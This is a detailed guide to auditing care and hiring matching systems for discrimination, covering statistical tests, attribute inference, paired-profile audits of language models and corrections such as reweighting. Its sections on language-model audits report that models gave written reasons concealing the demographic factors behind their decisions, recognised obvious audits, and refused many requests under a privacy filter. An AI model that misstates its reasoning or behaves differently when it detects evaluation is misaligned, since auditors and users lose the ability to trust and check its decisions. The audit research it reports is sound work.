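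They then applied the combined test to 2.8 million police stops by 56 Californian agencies. People want to avoid being searched, so the signs of discrimination against a group are that its members are searched more often and that those searches find something less often. The combined test indicated discrimination against Black people at 33 agencies and against Hispanic people at 32. The outcome test alone would have suggested that about a third of the agencies discriminated against white people relative to Black people.

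At the home-care agency, coordinators chose men less often. If men's placements lasted longer than women's, both tests would suggest bias against men. If they ended sooner, the combined test would be inconclusive. The coordinators could still be biased in that case, since they may have skipped most men without assessing them.

The agency may also have too few men to tell whether their success rate differs from women's. If about 80% of women's placements lasted, men's rate would have to be nearly 8 percentage points higher for the gap to reach two standard deviations.

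### Searching the notes

For free text, the auditor can start with the same phrase count as for recruitment codes, then check which phrases also go with a lower chance of selection. Suppose "strong personality" appears in the notes of 30% of the carers of colour and 5% of the white carers, and coordinators choose carers with that phrase half as often as carers without it. The auditor can then ask what each of those carers did to be described that way. The auditor should count only notes written before the choice, since a coordinator may write a note afterwards to justify a decision.

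A phrase search finds only wording that repeats. One coordinator might write "strong personality", another "a bit much for some clients" and a third "better with people who are used to it". Researchers have built tools that group such variations by meaning and describe in words what people favored in a set of choices. They built these tools mainly for chatbot training data, in which people repeatedly pick the better of two replies.

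#### What's In My Human Feedback?

Movva, Milli and colleagues (2026), in *What's in My Human Feedback?*, turn both replies in each pair into embeddings and subtract one from the other. A small neural network called a sparse autoencoder then breaks each difference into a few features, typically four of a possible 32. A language model reads examples in which a feature is strong and describes it in a phrase, such as "uses emojis". Another model checks that the phrase fits new examples. Finally, a regression estimates how much each feature raises or lowers a reply's chance of being chosen, controlling for the reply's length.

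The team analysed seven datasets, mostly of chatbot replies, with one from Reddit. On LMArena, a site where users compare chatbots, a reply that refused the user's request was 31 percentage points less likely to win, and many of the winning replies were toxic. The features achieved about two-thirds of a black-box model's improvement over guessing. In a dataset that included people's written reasons, 60% of the reasons matched at least one of the four active features, compared with 33% for randomly chosen inactive features.

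A description can still mislead readers about why people preferred some replies. In one dataset, replies that emphasised sustainability were 34 points less likely to win. Movva and colleagues read the examples and found that sustainability had little to do with the questions. Without that check, the result could be mistaken for hostility to environmentalism, even though most of the people choosing leaned left or towards the centre.

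#### Inverse Constitutional AI

*Inverse Constitutional AI* (Findeis, Hüllermeier and colleagues, 2024) uses a language model to propose the explanations directly. The model looks at one choice at a time and suggests rules that would explain it, such as "select the more polite output". The method then groups similar rules, keeps one from each group and tests how well each predicts the recorded choices. The rules that predict best form a short list, which the researchers call a constitution.

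Findeis and colleagues reversed every choice in a dataset to check that the method could find preferences a language model wouldn't expect. In the larger of their tests, a model agreed with 34% of the reversed choices without the list and 61% with it. Using the method on ordinary data, they found that people tended to choose overly long replies and, in some datasets, numbered lists. Findeis and colleagues stress that a rule that fits the choices may not be the reason for them.

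Movva and colleagues compared their method directly with Inverse Constitutional AI and found over 1.5 times as many statistically significant preferences with their own. They also report that Inverse Constitutional AI missed the preference against refusals on LMArena.

#### Using these methods on matching records

Neither team tried its method on matching records. An auditor could adapt the methods by pairing the notes on the chosen carer with the notes on each eligible carer the coordinator passed over. The invented agency's no-request cases would provide 6,000 such pairs. Because the four pairs from each case share the same chosen carer, the full set would provide less information than 6,000 independent pairs.

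These methods can't find a preference if the candidates never differ in the relevant way. If every shortlist for foster placements contains only heterosexual couples, the choices can't show whether staff would reject a gay couple. Language models may also suggest respectable explanations and overlook a code like "small hands". Movva and colleagues' approach looks more promising for finding codes, because it identifies differences between the texts before asking a model to describe them. *Conditional Hypothesis Generation for LLM-Based Text Analysis with Researcher-Specified Covariates* (2026) describes a newer method that can also account for variables an auditor chooses, such as distance and skills, when it selects features.

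Both kinds of analysis can compare individual staff. Movva and colleagues estimated a separate weight for each person and measured how much the weights varied. People generally preferred replies in bulleted lists to replies in paragraphs, but an estimated 18% preferred paragraphs. An agency whose coordinators have each handled only a few dozen cases could use the same model, because it treats their weights as variations around a common average. *Feedback Forensics* (2025), a successor to Inverse Constitutional AI, scores everyone on the same traits from −1 to +1.

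The auditor can also show coordinators the results. Wojtowicz, Nayak and Andreas (2026), in *From Weights to Words*, described people's apparent preferences to them after each choice and let them correct the descriptions. In experiments with about 900 people choosing films or judging moral dilemmas, the corrections made predictions of later choices more accurate. Coordinators have more reason to deny an embarrassing preference than someone choosing a film does, so the auditor shouldn't treat a denial as conclusive.

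Staff notes contain health details and other private information. An agency shouldn't send them to an outside language model without a contract and legal basis that allow it, and may be better off running a model on its own computers.

### Filling in missing attributes

All these tests require the auditor to know which group each person belongs to. Asking people is best, but when that isn't possible, auditors often infer gender from first names, as the Jobindex researchers did, or race from surnames and addresses.

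#### Gender from names

Name-to-gender tools look up how often men and women have a given name. Their accuracy varies with the tool and the names. *Inferring gender from first names* tested tools on authors with diverse nationalities. Genderize was right 96.6% of the time, and a free package for the programming language R was right 80% to 86% of the time. *Performance of name-to-gender inference* tested three tools on 11,999 marathon runners and found error rates between 4.8% and 8.7%.

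Gender is much harder to infer from Chinese names. *Who Gets Counted?* (2026) ran 10,000 of them through Genderize, which returned a gender for 79.3% and was right on 70.4% of those. Specifying that the names were Chinese made the results slightly more accurate, but Genderize then returned a gender for only half the names.

Tools that infer gender from names also assign everyone to one of two genders. *Edge interventions can mitigate demographic and prestige disparities* (2025), a study of computer scientists, misclassified all 15 people who had described themselves as non-binary.

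Even a small error rate can hide part of a preference. Suppose a tool mislabels 5% of the men and 5% of the women at the invented agency. The group labelled "men" then includes 300 appearances by women, whom coordinators chose far more often. The selection-rate ratio rises from 0.35 to 0.47, although the coordinators' choices haven't changed.

#### Race from surnames and addresses

The usual American method is Bayesian Improved Surname Geocoding (BISG). It starts with the racial make-up of everyone who has a certain surname, according to the census. It then adjusts these shares for the person's neighbourhood:

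probability of a race = (its share of the surname × the fraction of that race living in the area) / (the same product, added up over all races)

Suppose half the people with a person's surname are Black and half are white, and the person's area is home to 2 in 10,000 of the country's Black residents and 1 in 10,000 of its white residents. Multiplying the surname share by the area share for each group gives products in a ratio of 2 to 1, so the method estimates a 67% chance that the person is Black.

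In *How Proxy Race Distorts Regression-Based Fairness Audits*, Xin, Hooker and Huang (2026) tested a version of the standard method for inferring race that also uses first names. Among 1.85 million North Carolina voters who had stated their race, it labelled about 32% of the Black voters as white. In *STRATA*, Chalavadi, Leitch and Pastor (2025) found that the standard method labelled 28.0% of the non-white people in their test as white. Their own company's model reduced this to 17.8%, but they warn that even this model is suitable only for estimates about whole populations, not decisions about individuals.

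These errors usually make a gap look smaller, because each labelled group includes people who belong to another. At North Carolina's error rates, a true gap of 10 percentage points between Black and white selection rates would look like about 6.

Inferred race labels can also make a gap look larger. Xin and colleagues compared average car insurance prices for the postcodes, ages and genders of Black and white voters. The gap was $2.66 a month based on the voters' own answers about race, but $3.42 based on inferred labels. Wrong labels mix the two groups, which by itself would have reduced the gap to $1.71. But the labels were wrong more often in some neighbourhoods than in others, and insurance prices also depend on the neighbourhood. Care agencies have the same problem, because a carer's address affects both the guess about their race and their distance to clients.

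#### Why not to guess sexual orientation

No census table links names or addresses to sexual orientation, so guessing a person's orientation would have to rely on stereotypes or private details. *Fairness for Unobserved Characteristics* (2021), which reviews the effects of technology on queer communities, calls sexual orientation a "prototypical" example of an unobserved characteristic and describes such identity data as sensitive and unmeasurable.

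Even a tool that guessed sexuality with implausibly high accuracy would usually be wrong about the people it flagged as gay. Suppose 40 of 1,000 foster households are same-sex couples, and the tool classifies 95% of each group correctly. It would correctly flag 38 same-sex couples and wrongly flag 48 other households. The agency would then hold a list of 86 supposedly gay households, and a leak could harm everyone on it.

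A couple who apply as husband and husband have told the agency about their relationship, so an audit can use that entry without guessing. For single carers, an anonymous, voluntary survey is safer than guessing from their records.

#### What an agency may hold

In the United States, limits on collecting data about race depend on the sector. Xin and colleagues explain that mortgage lenders must collect and report an applicant's race, while lenders generally may not collect it for other loans. Regulators began to infer race partly because it was missing from the data on those other loans, and they did so in a 2013 case against Ally Bank over car loans. The ban covers lenders, so a care agency would have to check the rules for employers and for its state.

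The EU AI Act's new article lets an agency use data on ethnicity or sexual orientation for a bias audit, under the strict conditions described earlier. Inferred labels should get the same protection as people's own answers.

Wherever the agency is, it should keep these data separate from the matching system and hidden from coordinators. *Counterfactual, Per-Decision Bias Auditing for Automated Hiring* uses protected attributes only to audit decisions, never to score candidates.

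### When the group is small

Suppose a fostering service has 1,000 equally eligible households, of which 40 are same-sex couples, and makes 1,000 placements. If staff ignored sexual orientation, same-sex couples would receive about 40 of them, but they receive 28.

The standard deviation is √(1,000 × 0.04 × 0.96), or about 6.2, so the gap is about 1.9 standard deviations, which isn't significant by the common cut-off of two. But the selection-rate ratio is about 0.69, well below the four-fifths threshold, and chance alone would produce a shortfall this large only about 3% of the time.

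A file of 1,000 placements is too small for a clear answer. If staff gave same-sex couples 30% fewer placements than their share, a test on the file would detect it less than half the time. Raising that chance, called the test's statistical power, to the common target of 80% would take about 1,900 placements. The service could combine several years of records, or pool its records with those of other agencies, provided the staff and rules were similar.

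Separating gay male and lesbian couples may help detect a gap, even though it makes the groups smaller. Suppose there are 20 couples in each group. If the lesbian couples received 20 placements and the gay male couples 8, the gap for the gay male couples would be about 2.7 standard deviations. If each group received 14, both gaps would be about 1.4. The auditor should plan this split before looking at the results, because someone who tries enough subgroups will eventually find a large gap by chance.

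The auditor should also report a range, because a manager who reads only "not significant" could easily take that as an all-clear and train the model on the file. Given 28 placements, the long-run average could plausibly be anywhere from 18 to 38, so the service may be giving same-sex couples fewer than half the placements it should, or nearly all of them. Tests that query the trained model with invented profiles aren't limited by small numbers, since the auditor can create as many same-sex couples as needed.

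## Testing the trained matching system

An auditor can run a paired-profile test on a trained matching system by entering the same carer twice, once as a man and once as a woman, and comparing the results. Past placements, by contrast, can't show whether a coordinator would have made the same choice if the carer had been a woman. *The Geography of Algorithmic Judgment* (2026) describes a human version of this test that fair-housing investigators have long used. They send home-seekers of different races but similar backgrounds and needs to the same agent, then check whether the agent recommends similar homes and areas.

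### Running a paired-profile test

At the invented home-care agency, an auditor would take these steps:

1. Choose real no-request cases that the model did not see in training, each with the carers who were eligible that day.
2. Pick one carer in each case and make a copy that differs only in gender. This means changing the gender column, if there is one, and also the name, title, pronouns and words like "father" in the notes.
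3. Run the ranking once with each version, leaving the other carers as they are.
4. Record the carer's score, rank, and whether they made the top k, meaning the first k names, which are the ones the coordinator sees.
5. Rerun some cases with no change, and others with a trivial change such as a different hobby, to see how much the results vary anyway.

The score alone can be misleading, because a weight of −0.04 on being a man barely lowers a male carer's score but still ranks him last among otherwise equal carers.

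Top-k inclusion usually matters most, because people tend to accept what a system recommends. *Linguistic Triggers of Gender and Racial Bias in Open-Weight LLMs* (2026) reports that people in the experiment by Wilson and colleagues followed even moderately biased hiring advice up to 90% of the time.

In most pairs, both versions will get the same result, so the evidence comes from the pairs that flip. Suppose the auditor tests 400 cases and the coordinator sees the top three carers. In 90 cases the carer makes the top three only when listed as a woman, and in 10 only when listed as a man. McNemar's test compares these two counts. If gender made no difference, the 100 flips would split about evenly, and the difference between the counts would have a standard deviation of √100, or 10. The actual difference is 80, or eight standard deviations.

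The auditor should also report the total number of flips. If 50 cases had flipped each way, the average effect would be zero, but gender would still have changed the result for a quarter of the carers.

### The LSE study of care notes

A study from the London School of Economics (LSE) shows that a good swap can take a lot of work. In *Evaluating gender bias in large language models in long-term care*, Rickman (2025) tested language models that summarise social workers' notes. More than half of England's local authorities use language models to support social workers, according to the LSE press release *AI tools risk downplaying women's health needs in social care* (2025), though it is unclear which models they use.

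Rickman started with records of 3,046 older people receiving care in London and selected social workers' descriptions of their needs. He removed any that would not make sense with the gender changed, such as those that mentioned domestic violence or a mastectomy. He then used Llama 3, a language model from Meta, to swap the gender in each remaining description. He discarded pairs whose sentence or word counts didn't match, which left descriptions of 617 people.

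Four models summarised both versions at six different length limits. This produced 29,616 summaries, or 14,808 pairs. (The press release says 29,616 pairs, but that is the number of individual summaries.)

| Model | Physical health terms, female versions | Physical health terms, male versions | Words used significantly more for one gender |
|---|---|---|---|
| BART (2019) | 6,735 | 6,734 | 21 |
| T5 (2019) | 5,568 | 5,640 | 2 |
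| Gemma (2024) | 14,391 | 15,065 | 34 |
| Llama 3 (2024) | 13,696 | 13,618 | 0 |

Only Gemma, a Google model, differed significantly in its use of physical health terms for men and women. It also used more mental health terms for men. It wrote "complex" 167 times about men and 105 times about women, and 18 of its 19 uses of "disabled" were about men. In one pair of summaries, the man had "delirium, a chest infection, and Covid 19", while the woman had "subsequent health complications". Rickman searched for diagnoses that the models had made up and found only 18 across all the summaries, so Gemma was mostly leaving out women's problems rather than inventing men's.

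Rickman also tested his measuring tools, and dropped one of three programs for rating the tone of a text because it gave different ratings to the male and female versions of the original notes. An auditor who uses software to grade a matching system's written output should test that software the same way.

The study tested only the models' summaries. A matching system that relied on Gemma's summaries might underestimate a woman's needs and recommend a carer with too little training, but that would need its own test. The study also swapped the client's gender, while most of the staff preferences discussed so far concern the carer's. Still, two models released in the same year gave very different results, so an agency needs to test the model it uses.

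### What a swap misses

Suppose the auditor runs the gender swap on the invented agency's second model, which the agency trained without the gender column. This model uses job history but not names or gender, so every man gets the same score as his female copy. The test detects no bias, even though the model still disadvantages men by deducting 0.68 points for a past job in building or driving.

To find this, the auditor can vary job history and gender separately and test all four combinations. A former builder would lose those points whether listed as a man or a woman. Retraining the model with gender included would then show whether the job is standing in for gender.

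Keita, Alhamadani and colleagues (2026), in *Before a Human Reads the Name*, used this kind of design on 300 résumés. They varied the name, title and pronouns separately from descriptive wording, such as "technical lead" for men and "people manager" for women. Four language models, each in two recruiter roles, then estimated a salary for each version. The male-coded wording raised the estimate in all eight combinations of model and role, while the male name, title and pronouns raised it in only four.

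Where the name, title and pronouns had a detectable effect, they accounted for about a third to three-fifths of the gap between the original male and female versions. A name swap would have missed the rest, but some of the wording could be relevant to the job, since "technical lead" and "people manager" describe different experience.

Hobbies can also reveal gender. For *Small Changes, Big Impact* (2026), Tan, Khoo and colleagues wrote 100 nameless résumés for jobs in Singapore, then added languages, activities, volunteering and hobbies typical of different groups. A language model could barely identify gender from languages alone, but it was almost always right when given all four types of detail. The researchers then had 18 models score the résumés, and the male versions ranked higher on average in all four ethnic groups.

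In fostering, a couple's record shows their sexuality through the partner's name, the pronouns and the description of the relationship, so the auditor has to change all three together. The auditor needs two altered copies of each heterosexual couple's record, one with two men and one with two women, because foster agencies in the email experiment treated gay male and lesbian couples differently.

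### Selection-rate ratios

The auditor can also have the system rank real candidates and calculate the selection-rate ratio as for past placements, but count a candidate as selected if the system ranks them in the top k.

The four-fifths rule divides each group's rate by the highest group's rate and flags any ratio below 0.8. This threshold is only a rule of thumb for deciding what to investigate, because a ratio of 0.75 could have a good explanation and a system with a ratio of 0.85 could still have a serious problem.

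Suppose another home-care agency receives 1,000 requests, each with two men and two women available, and its system recommends one carer for each:

| Client's wish | Requests | Men recommended | Women recommended | Men's rate divided by women's |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| A man | 250 | 250 | 0 | – |
| A woman | 150 | 0 | 150 | – |
| None stated | 600 | 210 | 390 | 0.54 |
| All requests | 1,000 | 460 | 540 | 0.85 |

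The overall ratio of 0.85 passes the four-fifths rule only because more clients asked for a man than for a woman. Among clients who made no request, the system recommended men about half as often as women. The auditor should therefore calculate the ratio for these clients separately.

#### Comparing people with the same qualifications

A conditional selection-rate ratio compares people with the same qualifications. Suppose that in the no-request cases, men and women each appear 1,000 times as candidates. Some have a certificate in dementia care, which the work requires more and more often:

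| | Men: appearances | Men: recommended | Women: appearances | Women: recommended | Ratio |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| With certificate | 600 | 180 (30%) | 300 | 150 (50%) | 0.60 |
| Without certificate | 400 | 40 (10%) | 700 | 70 (10%) | 1.00 |
| All | 1,000 | 220 (22%) | 1,000 | 220 (22%) | 1.00 |

The overall ratio is 1, yet a man with a certificate has a much lower chance of being matched than a woman with one. Men's better qualifications offset this disadvantage in the overall ratio. The auditor should compare men and women only on qualifications that coordinators didn't influence, for the same reason that a "good fit" rating is a poor control when analyzing the records.

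In *PopResume*, Yu, Park and Moon (2026) found this kind of cancellation in language models. They generated about 60,900 résumés in which education, experience, names and home states varied with gender and race as they do in the US population. They then estimated how much of each model's bias came through qualifications, how much through proxies such as names, and how much through neither. In 6 of 120 tests, opposite effects cancelled out, leaving almost no overall gap. The method depends on deciding in advance which features are qualifications, and they acknowledge that others might classify the features differently.

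### Looking for proxies inside the model

An auditor who can read the model's code can look for proxies directly. *Proxy Discrimination in Data-Driven Systems* (Datta, Fredrikson and colleagues, 2017) defines a model as using a proxy if an intermediate result in its computation is associated with the protected attribute and influences the output.

To measure association, Datta and colleagues compare the intermediate result X with the attribute Z:

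association = 1 − (H(X|Z) + H(Z|X)) / H(X,Z)

H is entropy, a measure of uncertainty in bits. H(X|Z) is the uncertainty about X that remains once Z is known, and H(X,Z) is the uncertainty about both together. An association of 0 means X and Z are unrelated, and 1 means each completely determines the other. Influence is the chance that the output changes if the auditor replaces one person's intermediate result with another randomly chosen person's.

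#### A small decision tree

Suppose a home-care agency uses this decision tree:

- Has the carer worked in building or driving?
  - No: recommend the carer.
  - Yes: does the carer have a dementia certificate?
    - Yes: recommend the carer.
    - No: don't recommend the carer.

The agency has 200 men and 200 women. Of these, 120 men and 10 women have worked in building or driving, and half of every group has the certificate. The tree recommends 70% of the men and 97.5% of the women.

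For the question about past jobs, the two conditional entropies add up to about 1.35 bits and the joint entropy is about 1.63, so the association with gender is 1 − 1.35/1.63, or about 0.17. Two randomly chosen carers have different answers 44% of the time. The answer affects the recommendation only for the half without a certificate, so its influence is about 0.22. The auditor can compare it with other information about the carers:

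| Information | Association with gender | Influence on the recommendation |
|---|---|---|
| Worked in building or driving | 0.17 | 0.22 |
| Has a dementia certificate | 0 | 0.16 |
| Title (Mr or Ms), which the tree never reads | 1 | 0 |

Only the past job has both association and influence. The auditor has to choose how much of each to tolerate, and people still have to judge whether a proxy is justified. For example, the agency might have a defence if building work made someone a worse carer.

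A paired-profile test can find proxies that selection rates miss. Datta and colleagues describe a bank that lends to people from mainly white zip codes only if they are very interested in a loan, and to people from mainly Black zip codes only if they are not. If half of each group is very interested, the bank approves both groups equally often, but the people it approves in Black areas are those least likely to accept the loan. Changing only the zip code in each profile would reverse every decision, half from approval to rejection and half from rejection to approval.

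The method requires access to the code and to people's protected attributes. It suits decision trees and regressions, whose parts an auditor can list, but a large language model has far too many parts to check one by one.

#### Predicting the attribute

A simpler check is to train a second model to predict gender from the matching system's inputs. If it does no better than guessing, the inputs probably reveal little about gender, although a more powerful model might still find a pattern. If it does well, the matching system could use gender but may not, just as the tree in the example ignores titles that reveal gender perfectly.

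The auditor can also try to predict gender from the system's score. At the invented agency, men make up 20% of candidates in the no-request cases but 75% of those who lose points for a past job, so a low score helps predict that a carer is a man. This test comes closer to showing that the system uses gender, because the score is the system's output. But the score could also predict gender because more women than men have a relevant certificate. Failing to predict gender from the score wouldn't prove that the system is fair either, since the bank's decisions were unfair even though nobody could tell an applicant's race from them.

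### Audits of language models

Some matching systems ask a general-purpose language model to rate candidates. If the model has never been given the agency's records, any bias it has did not come from the agency's past choices. Staff preferences can still enter if the agency trains the model further on its placements, or if an employee writes a preference into the model's instructions (the prompt).

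*Can LLMs Hire Fairly?* (Gao, Jiang and Yan, 2026) tested whether 14 models would invite applicants for real entry-level jobs in the United States to a phone interview. Each model was given 24,024 pairs of applications that were identical except that one had a typically white name and the other a typically Black name. GPT-3.5-turbo, from 2023, accepted only the application with the white name in 953 pairs and only the one with the Black name in 443, so its acceptance rate was 2.1 percentage points higher for white names.

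None of the models from 2024 or later significantly favoured white names, and several favoured Black names, by up to 3 points. Most of the newer models also favoured women, by up to 5.8 points. GPT-5.4-mini, from March 2026, had no significant gap by race or gender.

Newer models may not favour women in every task. In Keita and colleagues' main experiment, five models estimated salaries for 2,484 résumés, and all five gave the male versions estimates that were 1% to 3% higher on average. The male and female versions differed in wording as well as names, and four of the five models date from 2024 or earlier. An agency should test the model on the task it plans to use it for, whether that is choosing, scoring or writing a summary.

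#### Does realistic context change the result?

*Robustly Improving LLM Fairness in Realistic Settings via Interpretability* (Karvonen and Marks, 2025) found that a model could pass a simple test and fail a more realistic one. Every prompt told the model not to discriminate. With short prompts, the gaps by race and gender were small. When the researchers added details of a company's name, location and culture, the gap for Mistral Small 24B rose from 2 to 11 percentage points in favour of Black candidates, and the gaps for GPT-4o, Claude 4 Sonnet and Gemini 2.5 Flash reached 6 to 9 points.

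The effect was hard to predict. Asking these last models to reason before answering removed the gap, but it returned when the prompt limited acceptance to the top 10% of candidates. Cutting the phrases about diversity from the company's description made little difference. When bias appeared, it always favoured Black and female candidates.

*Gender Bias in LLM Hiring Decisions* (2026) tested five models on Japanese-style résumés and found that they favoured women even when instructed to ignore names and gender.

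Other tests have found no clear demographic bias. Vohra and Ravikiran (2026), in *The Audit Decides the Verdict*, sent 40,726 requests about hiring, lending and medical triage to five models, changing only the applicant's name. None of their 36 planned comparisons was significant after correction for multiple tests. To check their method, they also planted artificial disparities of known sizes, which it detected.

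Their results suggest that an auditor should list candidates in both orders, because models preferred whichever came first. This effect was as large as any demographic effect they measured. Test cases should also look like the agency's normal requests, because the models nearly always recognised an obvious audit.

The tests differ in models, prompts and tasks, so they don't show how much context matters in general. I would trust a test that used the agency's own prompt, real requests and usual shortlist length more than any published result.

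#### Do the model's reasons reveal bias?

A model's written reasoning often doesn't reveal that race or gender affected its decision. Karvonen and Marks looked at 63 résumés for which Claude 4 Sonnet changed its decision when they changed the candidate's race or gender. Its written reasoning never mentioned either as a factor.

Arcuschin, Chanin and colleagues (2026), in *Biases in the Blind Spot*, found more mixed results across seven models. They used a language model to suggest features that might affect decisions, create pairs of applications that differed in one of those features, and check the reasons given when the two applications got different decisions. They counted a bias as hidden if the feature appeared in the tested model's reasons in no more than 30% of those cases. In hiring, several models had hidden preferences of about 3 to 5 percentage points for women or Black candidates.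 In other models, gender or race appeared in the reasons too often for the bias to count as hidden.

This method can also find preferences that nobody thought to test for. One model, QwQ-32B, favoured Spanish speakers by 4 points, but its output usually didn't mention this preference. A care agency could use the method on its own profiles, but would have to decide whether each preference was inappropriate, since speaking Spanish may be useful to a client.

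Requiring a model to give reasons doesn't reliably reduce bias either. When Tan and colleagues asked models to explain their reasoning before choosing, the average gap between groups rose slightly, though some models improved and others got worse. Reasons can help a coordinator check a recommendation, but auditors still need to compare the model's decisions.

### How the tests can fail

Selection-rate ratios are as unreliable for small groups here as they are in the records. Paired profiles avoid that problem, but 1,000 versions of one carer's profile show only how the system treats people like that carer, so the auditor should start from many different real cases.

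**Unrealistic profiles and weak signals.** An auditor who turns a husband and wife into two husbands may leave in a wedding date of 1998, when no US state allowed same-sex marriage. The system could then react to the odd date and not to the couple being gay. Someone who knows the records should read a sample of the pairs. Signs of identity can also be too weak. When Keita and colleagues asked four models which group each version was meant to signal, the models were right for only 48% of the Native American versions and 8% of the white ones, mostly because they answered that they couldn't tell. If a system doesn't pick up the sign, finding no difference in its results is weak evidence that it is unbiased.

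If a vendor refuses to show its code, an auditor can't search for internal proxies but can still run paired profiles through an ordinary account, unless the contract forbids it. An agency should therefore get written permission to use invented profiles before buying the system. If the vendor forbids this too, the agency can calculate selection rates from the recommendations it receives, provided it saves the full list of eligible people each time. It shouldn't accept the vendor's assurances instead. *Linguistic Triggers of Gender and Racial Bias in Open-Weight LLMs* cites research showing that claims about reducing bias in commercial hiring tools often lack evidence.

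**Drift after release.** A result applies only to the version tested. In Gao and colleagues' study, OpenAI's models favoured white names in 2023 and Black names in 2024, and showed no significant gap in 2026. A vendor that replaced one of these models with the next could change the direction of the bias without changing anything the coordinator sees. The agency should keep a few hundred pairs and rerun them whenever the model, prompt or weights change. If the vendor doesn't announce changes, the agency should rerun them every month, adding some new pairs each time in case the vendor has tuned the system to the old ones.

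## Correcting the data, the model and the staff's workflow

An agency can correct for staff preferences in the intake form, the labels, the training data, the model, or the way coordinators act on the ranked list. Early corrections tend to take less work because they also fix what comes later. But a better form doesn't correct the thousands of records already on file, so most agencies will need more than one remedy.

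### The intake form

The invented home-care agency has a single field for the preferred carer, and anyone can fill it in. Separate fields would keep the client's wishes apart from the coordinator's:

| Field | Source | Does the matching system read it? |
|---|---|---|
| Client's request and the task it covers | The client's own answer | Yes, if the law allows |
| Who made the request, when and why | The employee who took it down | No, it is for auditors |
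| Staff opinion, with a reason | The coordinator, under their own login | No |

The form should have no default answer for gender, race or any other protected attribute. Staff should ask every client whether they have a preference, and the software should treat a blank as "no preference". That will sometimes be wrong, because staff will forget to ask someone who wants a woman to wash them. For visits that include washing, the software should therefore require an answer before staff can save the form.

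The main drawback is the added time, which comes to about 167 hours if each of 2,000 requests takes five extra minutes. Coordinators can also still type their own preference into the client's field, so a manager should phone a random sample of clients to check that they made the requests on file.

### The label

Placement duration and client satisfaction are usually better labels than the coordinator's choice, but both can be biased too. A family that dislikes male carers may end a good carer's placement early, so the label reflects the family's prejudice instead of the coordinator's. A poor placement may last because the family has nobody else. The agency also has to wait six months for each result.

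Satisfaction scores have a similar problem. *Scale dichotomization reduces customer racial discrimination and income inequality*, by Sora Jun and colleagues, analysed 69,971 ratings on a home-services platform. Rice Business reports that under a five-star system, white workers were 3.5 percentage points more likely to get a perfect rating. The platform used ratings to calculate pay, and non-white workers earned 91 cents for every dollar white workers earned for the same work.

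The company then switched to thumbs up or thumbs down without announcing it, and the racial gap disappeared for new workers. The researchers think a two-point scale makes customers decide whether the work was good or bad, which leaves less room for personal beliefs. A care agency could easily make the same change, but its ratings would no longer distinguish good carers from excellent ones. A client could also still give every Black carer a thumbs down.

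### Reweighting the records

If the agency has to keep "chosen" as its label, it can change how much each record counts. Jiang and Nachum (2019), in *Identifying and Correcting Label Bias in Machine Learning*, assume that correct labels exist but nobody has seen them. The person who recorded the labels was biased but otherwise tried to be accurate, so the recorded labels are as close to the correct ones as that amount of bias allows. Jiang and Nachum prove that, under this assumption, training on the recorded labels with the right weights is equivalent to training on the correct labels, though with a slightly different mix of people. Their method finds the weights by trial:

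1. Train a model with equal weights.
2. Measure how far its selection rate for the disadvantaged group falls below the overall rate.
3. Increase the weight of that group's "chosen" records and reduce the weight of its "not chosen" records.
4. Retrain, and repeat until the gap closes.

The home-care example needs only one multiplier. If each of the 120 cases in which a coordinator chose a man is counted 2.875 times, the total for men is 345, compared with 1,380 for women. Men's share is then 20%, and the model learns a weight of 0 on being male. *Recovering from Biased Data* (2019) uses a similar multiplier for bias that wrongly marks some of a group's good candidates as bad, and proves that it can recover the best decision rule under certain conditions.

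Reweighting also removes the proxy's effect in this example. Once men's share is 20%, a past job in building or driving no longer helps predict who was chosen, so its weight falls to 0 too. Whoever prepares the training data needs to know each carer's gender, but gender doesn't have to be an input to the finished model.

The method can't supply information that the records lack. If coordinators had never chosen a man, no multiplier would help. If they skipped most men without assessing them, they weren't trying to be accurate, and the 120 choices may reveal little about which men are good carers. The multiplier also makes any quirks of those 120 cases count almost three times. The 20% target is right only if the men were equally suitable.

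In one test, Jiang and Nachum changed 20% of the labels in a set of handwritten digits to "2". A model trained on these labels was right 88.2% of the time without reweighting and 96.2% with it, compared with 97.9% for a model trained on the correct labels. On real data, equalising selection rates raised the error rate from 14.2% to 16.5% when predicting who earned over $50,000, and from 11.6% to 30.1% when predicting which communities had high crime. These errors are disagreements with the recorded labels, so if the labels were biased, some of the increase comes from the model correcting that bias.

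Relabelling, or changing some men's labels from "not chosen" to "chosen", is harder to defend. The agency would have to decide which men's labels to change, and Jiang and Nachum warn that a court might regard relabelling as training on falsified data.

The agency could also train only on coordinator A, who placed 90 men in 500 cases. It would lose two-thirds of its data, and the model would still learn a weight of about −0.13 on being male, enough to put men last in every tie.

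### Editing the model

The simplest edit is to train the model with the gender column, then set the weight on "male" to zero. The results below assume that carers are otherwise equal and that the software breaks ties at random:

| Model | Weight on "male" | Weight on past job | Men's share of top recommendations |
|---|---|---|---|
| Trained with gender, no edit | −1.06 | 0 | 0% |
| Trained with gender, then "male" set to 0 | 0 | 0 | 20% |
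| The same edit, but training had put some of the effect on past jobs | 0 | −0.1 | About 8% |
| Trained without gender | None | −0.68 | About 8% |

Training the model with the gender column and then setting its weight to zero works better here than deleting the column beforehand. The column's weight captures the whole effect of gender, which the weights on past jobs would otherwise pick up.

The third row is more realistic than the second because many training methods penalise large weights, which spreads an effect over correlated columns. A leftover weight of −0.1 still puts former builders and drivers last in every tie, so men get no more of the top places than if the agency had deleted the column. Where candidates differ, the remaining damage is smaller, since six months of extra experience would offset that weight.

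The agency could remove past jobs as well, but it would lose anything relevant in them that no other column records.

Removing information can make predictions worse. In *Understanding the Impact of Human Oversight on Discriminatory Outcomes in AI-Supported Decision-Making*, Gaudeul, Arrigoni and colleagues trained a model on data from 528 people to predict who would do well at a paid arithmetic task. Leaving out gender and nationality reduced its accuracy from 91.3% to 84.5%. The sample was small and there was no separate test set, so the exact figures are uncertain. For a model that predicts coordinators' choices, some loss of accuracy is desirable, because the most accurate model would copy their preferences.

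#### Language models

An agency that rates candidates with a language model can't remove a bias by setting a single weight to zero. *Gender Bias in LLM Hiring Decisions* and other tests have found that telling the model to ignore gender is unreliable. Hiding names can have side effects. The same study tested a privacy filter but had to leave GPT-4o out of the comparison because it refused 42% of the requests.

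Karvonen and Marks edited the models' activations, the numbers a model computes internally as it reads. They ran each model on invented profiles that differed in race or gender and averaged the activations for each group. The difference between two groups' averages is a direction associated with race or gender. Then, whenever the model read a real résumé, they shifted its activations along that direction to the midpoint between the groups.

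The edit was tested on four open models, using 111 real résumés for IT jobs, details about real companies, and four instructions against bias. With instructions alone, gaps in interview rates reached 12 percentage points across the study. With the edit, they were always below 2.5 points and typically below 1. The edit also worked when the only clue to race was an alumni group at a historically Black college, which would have remained visible if only names were hidden.

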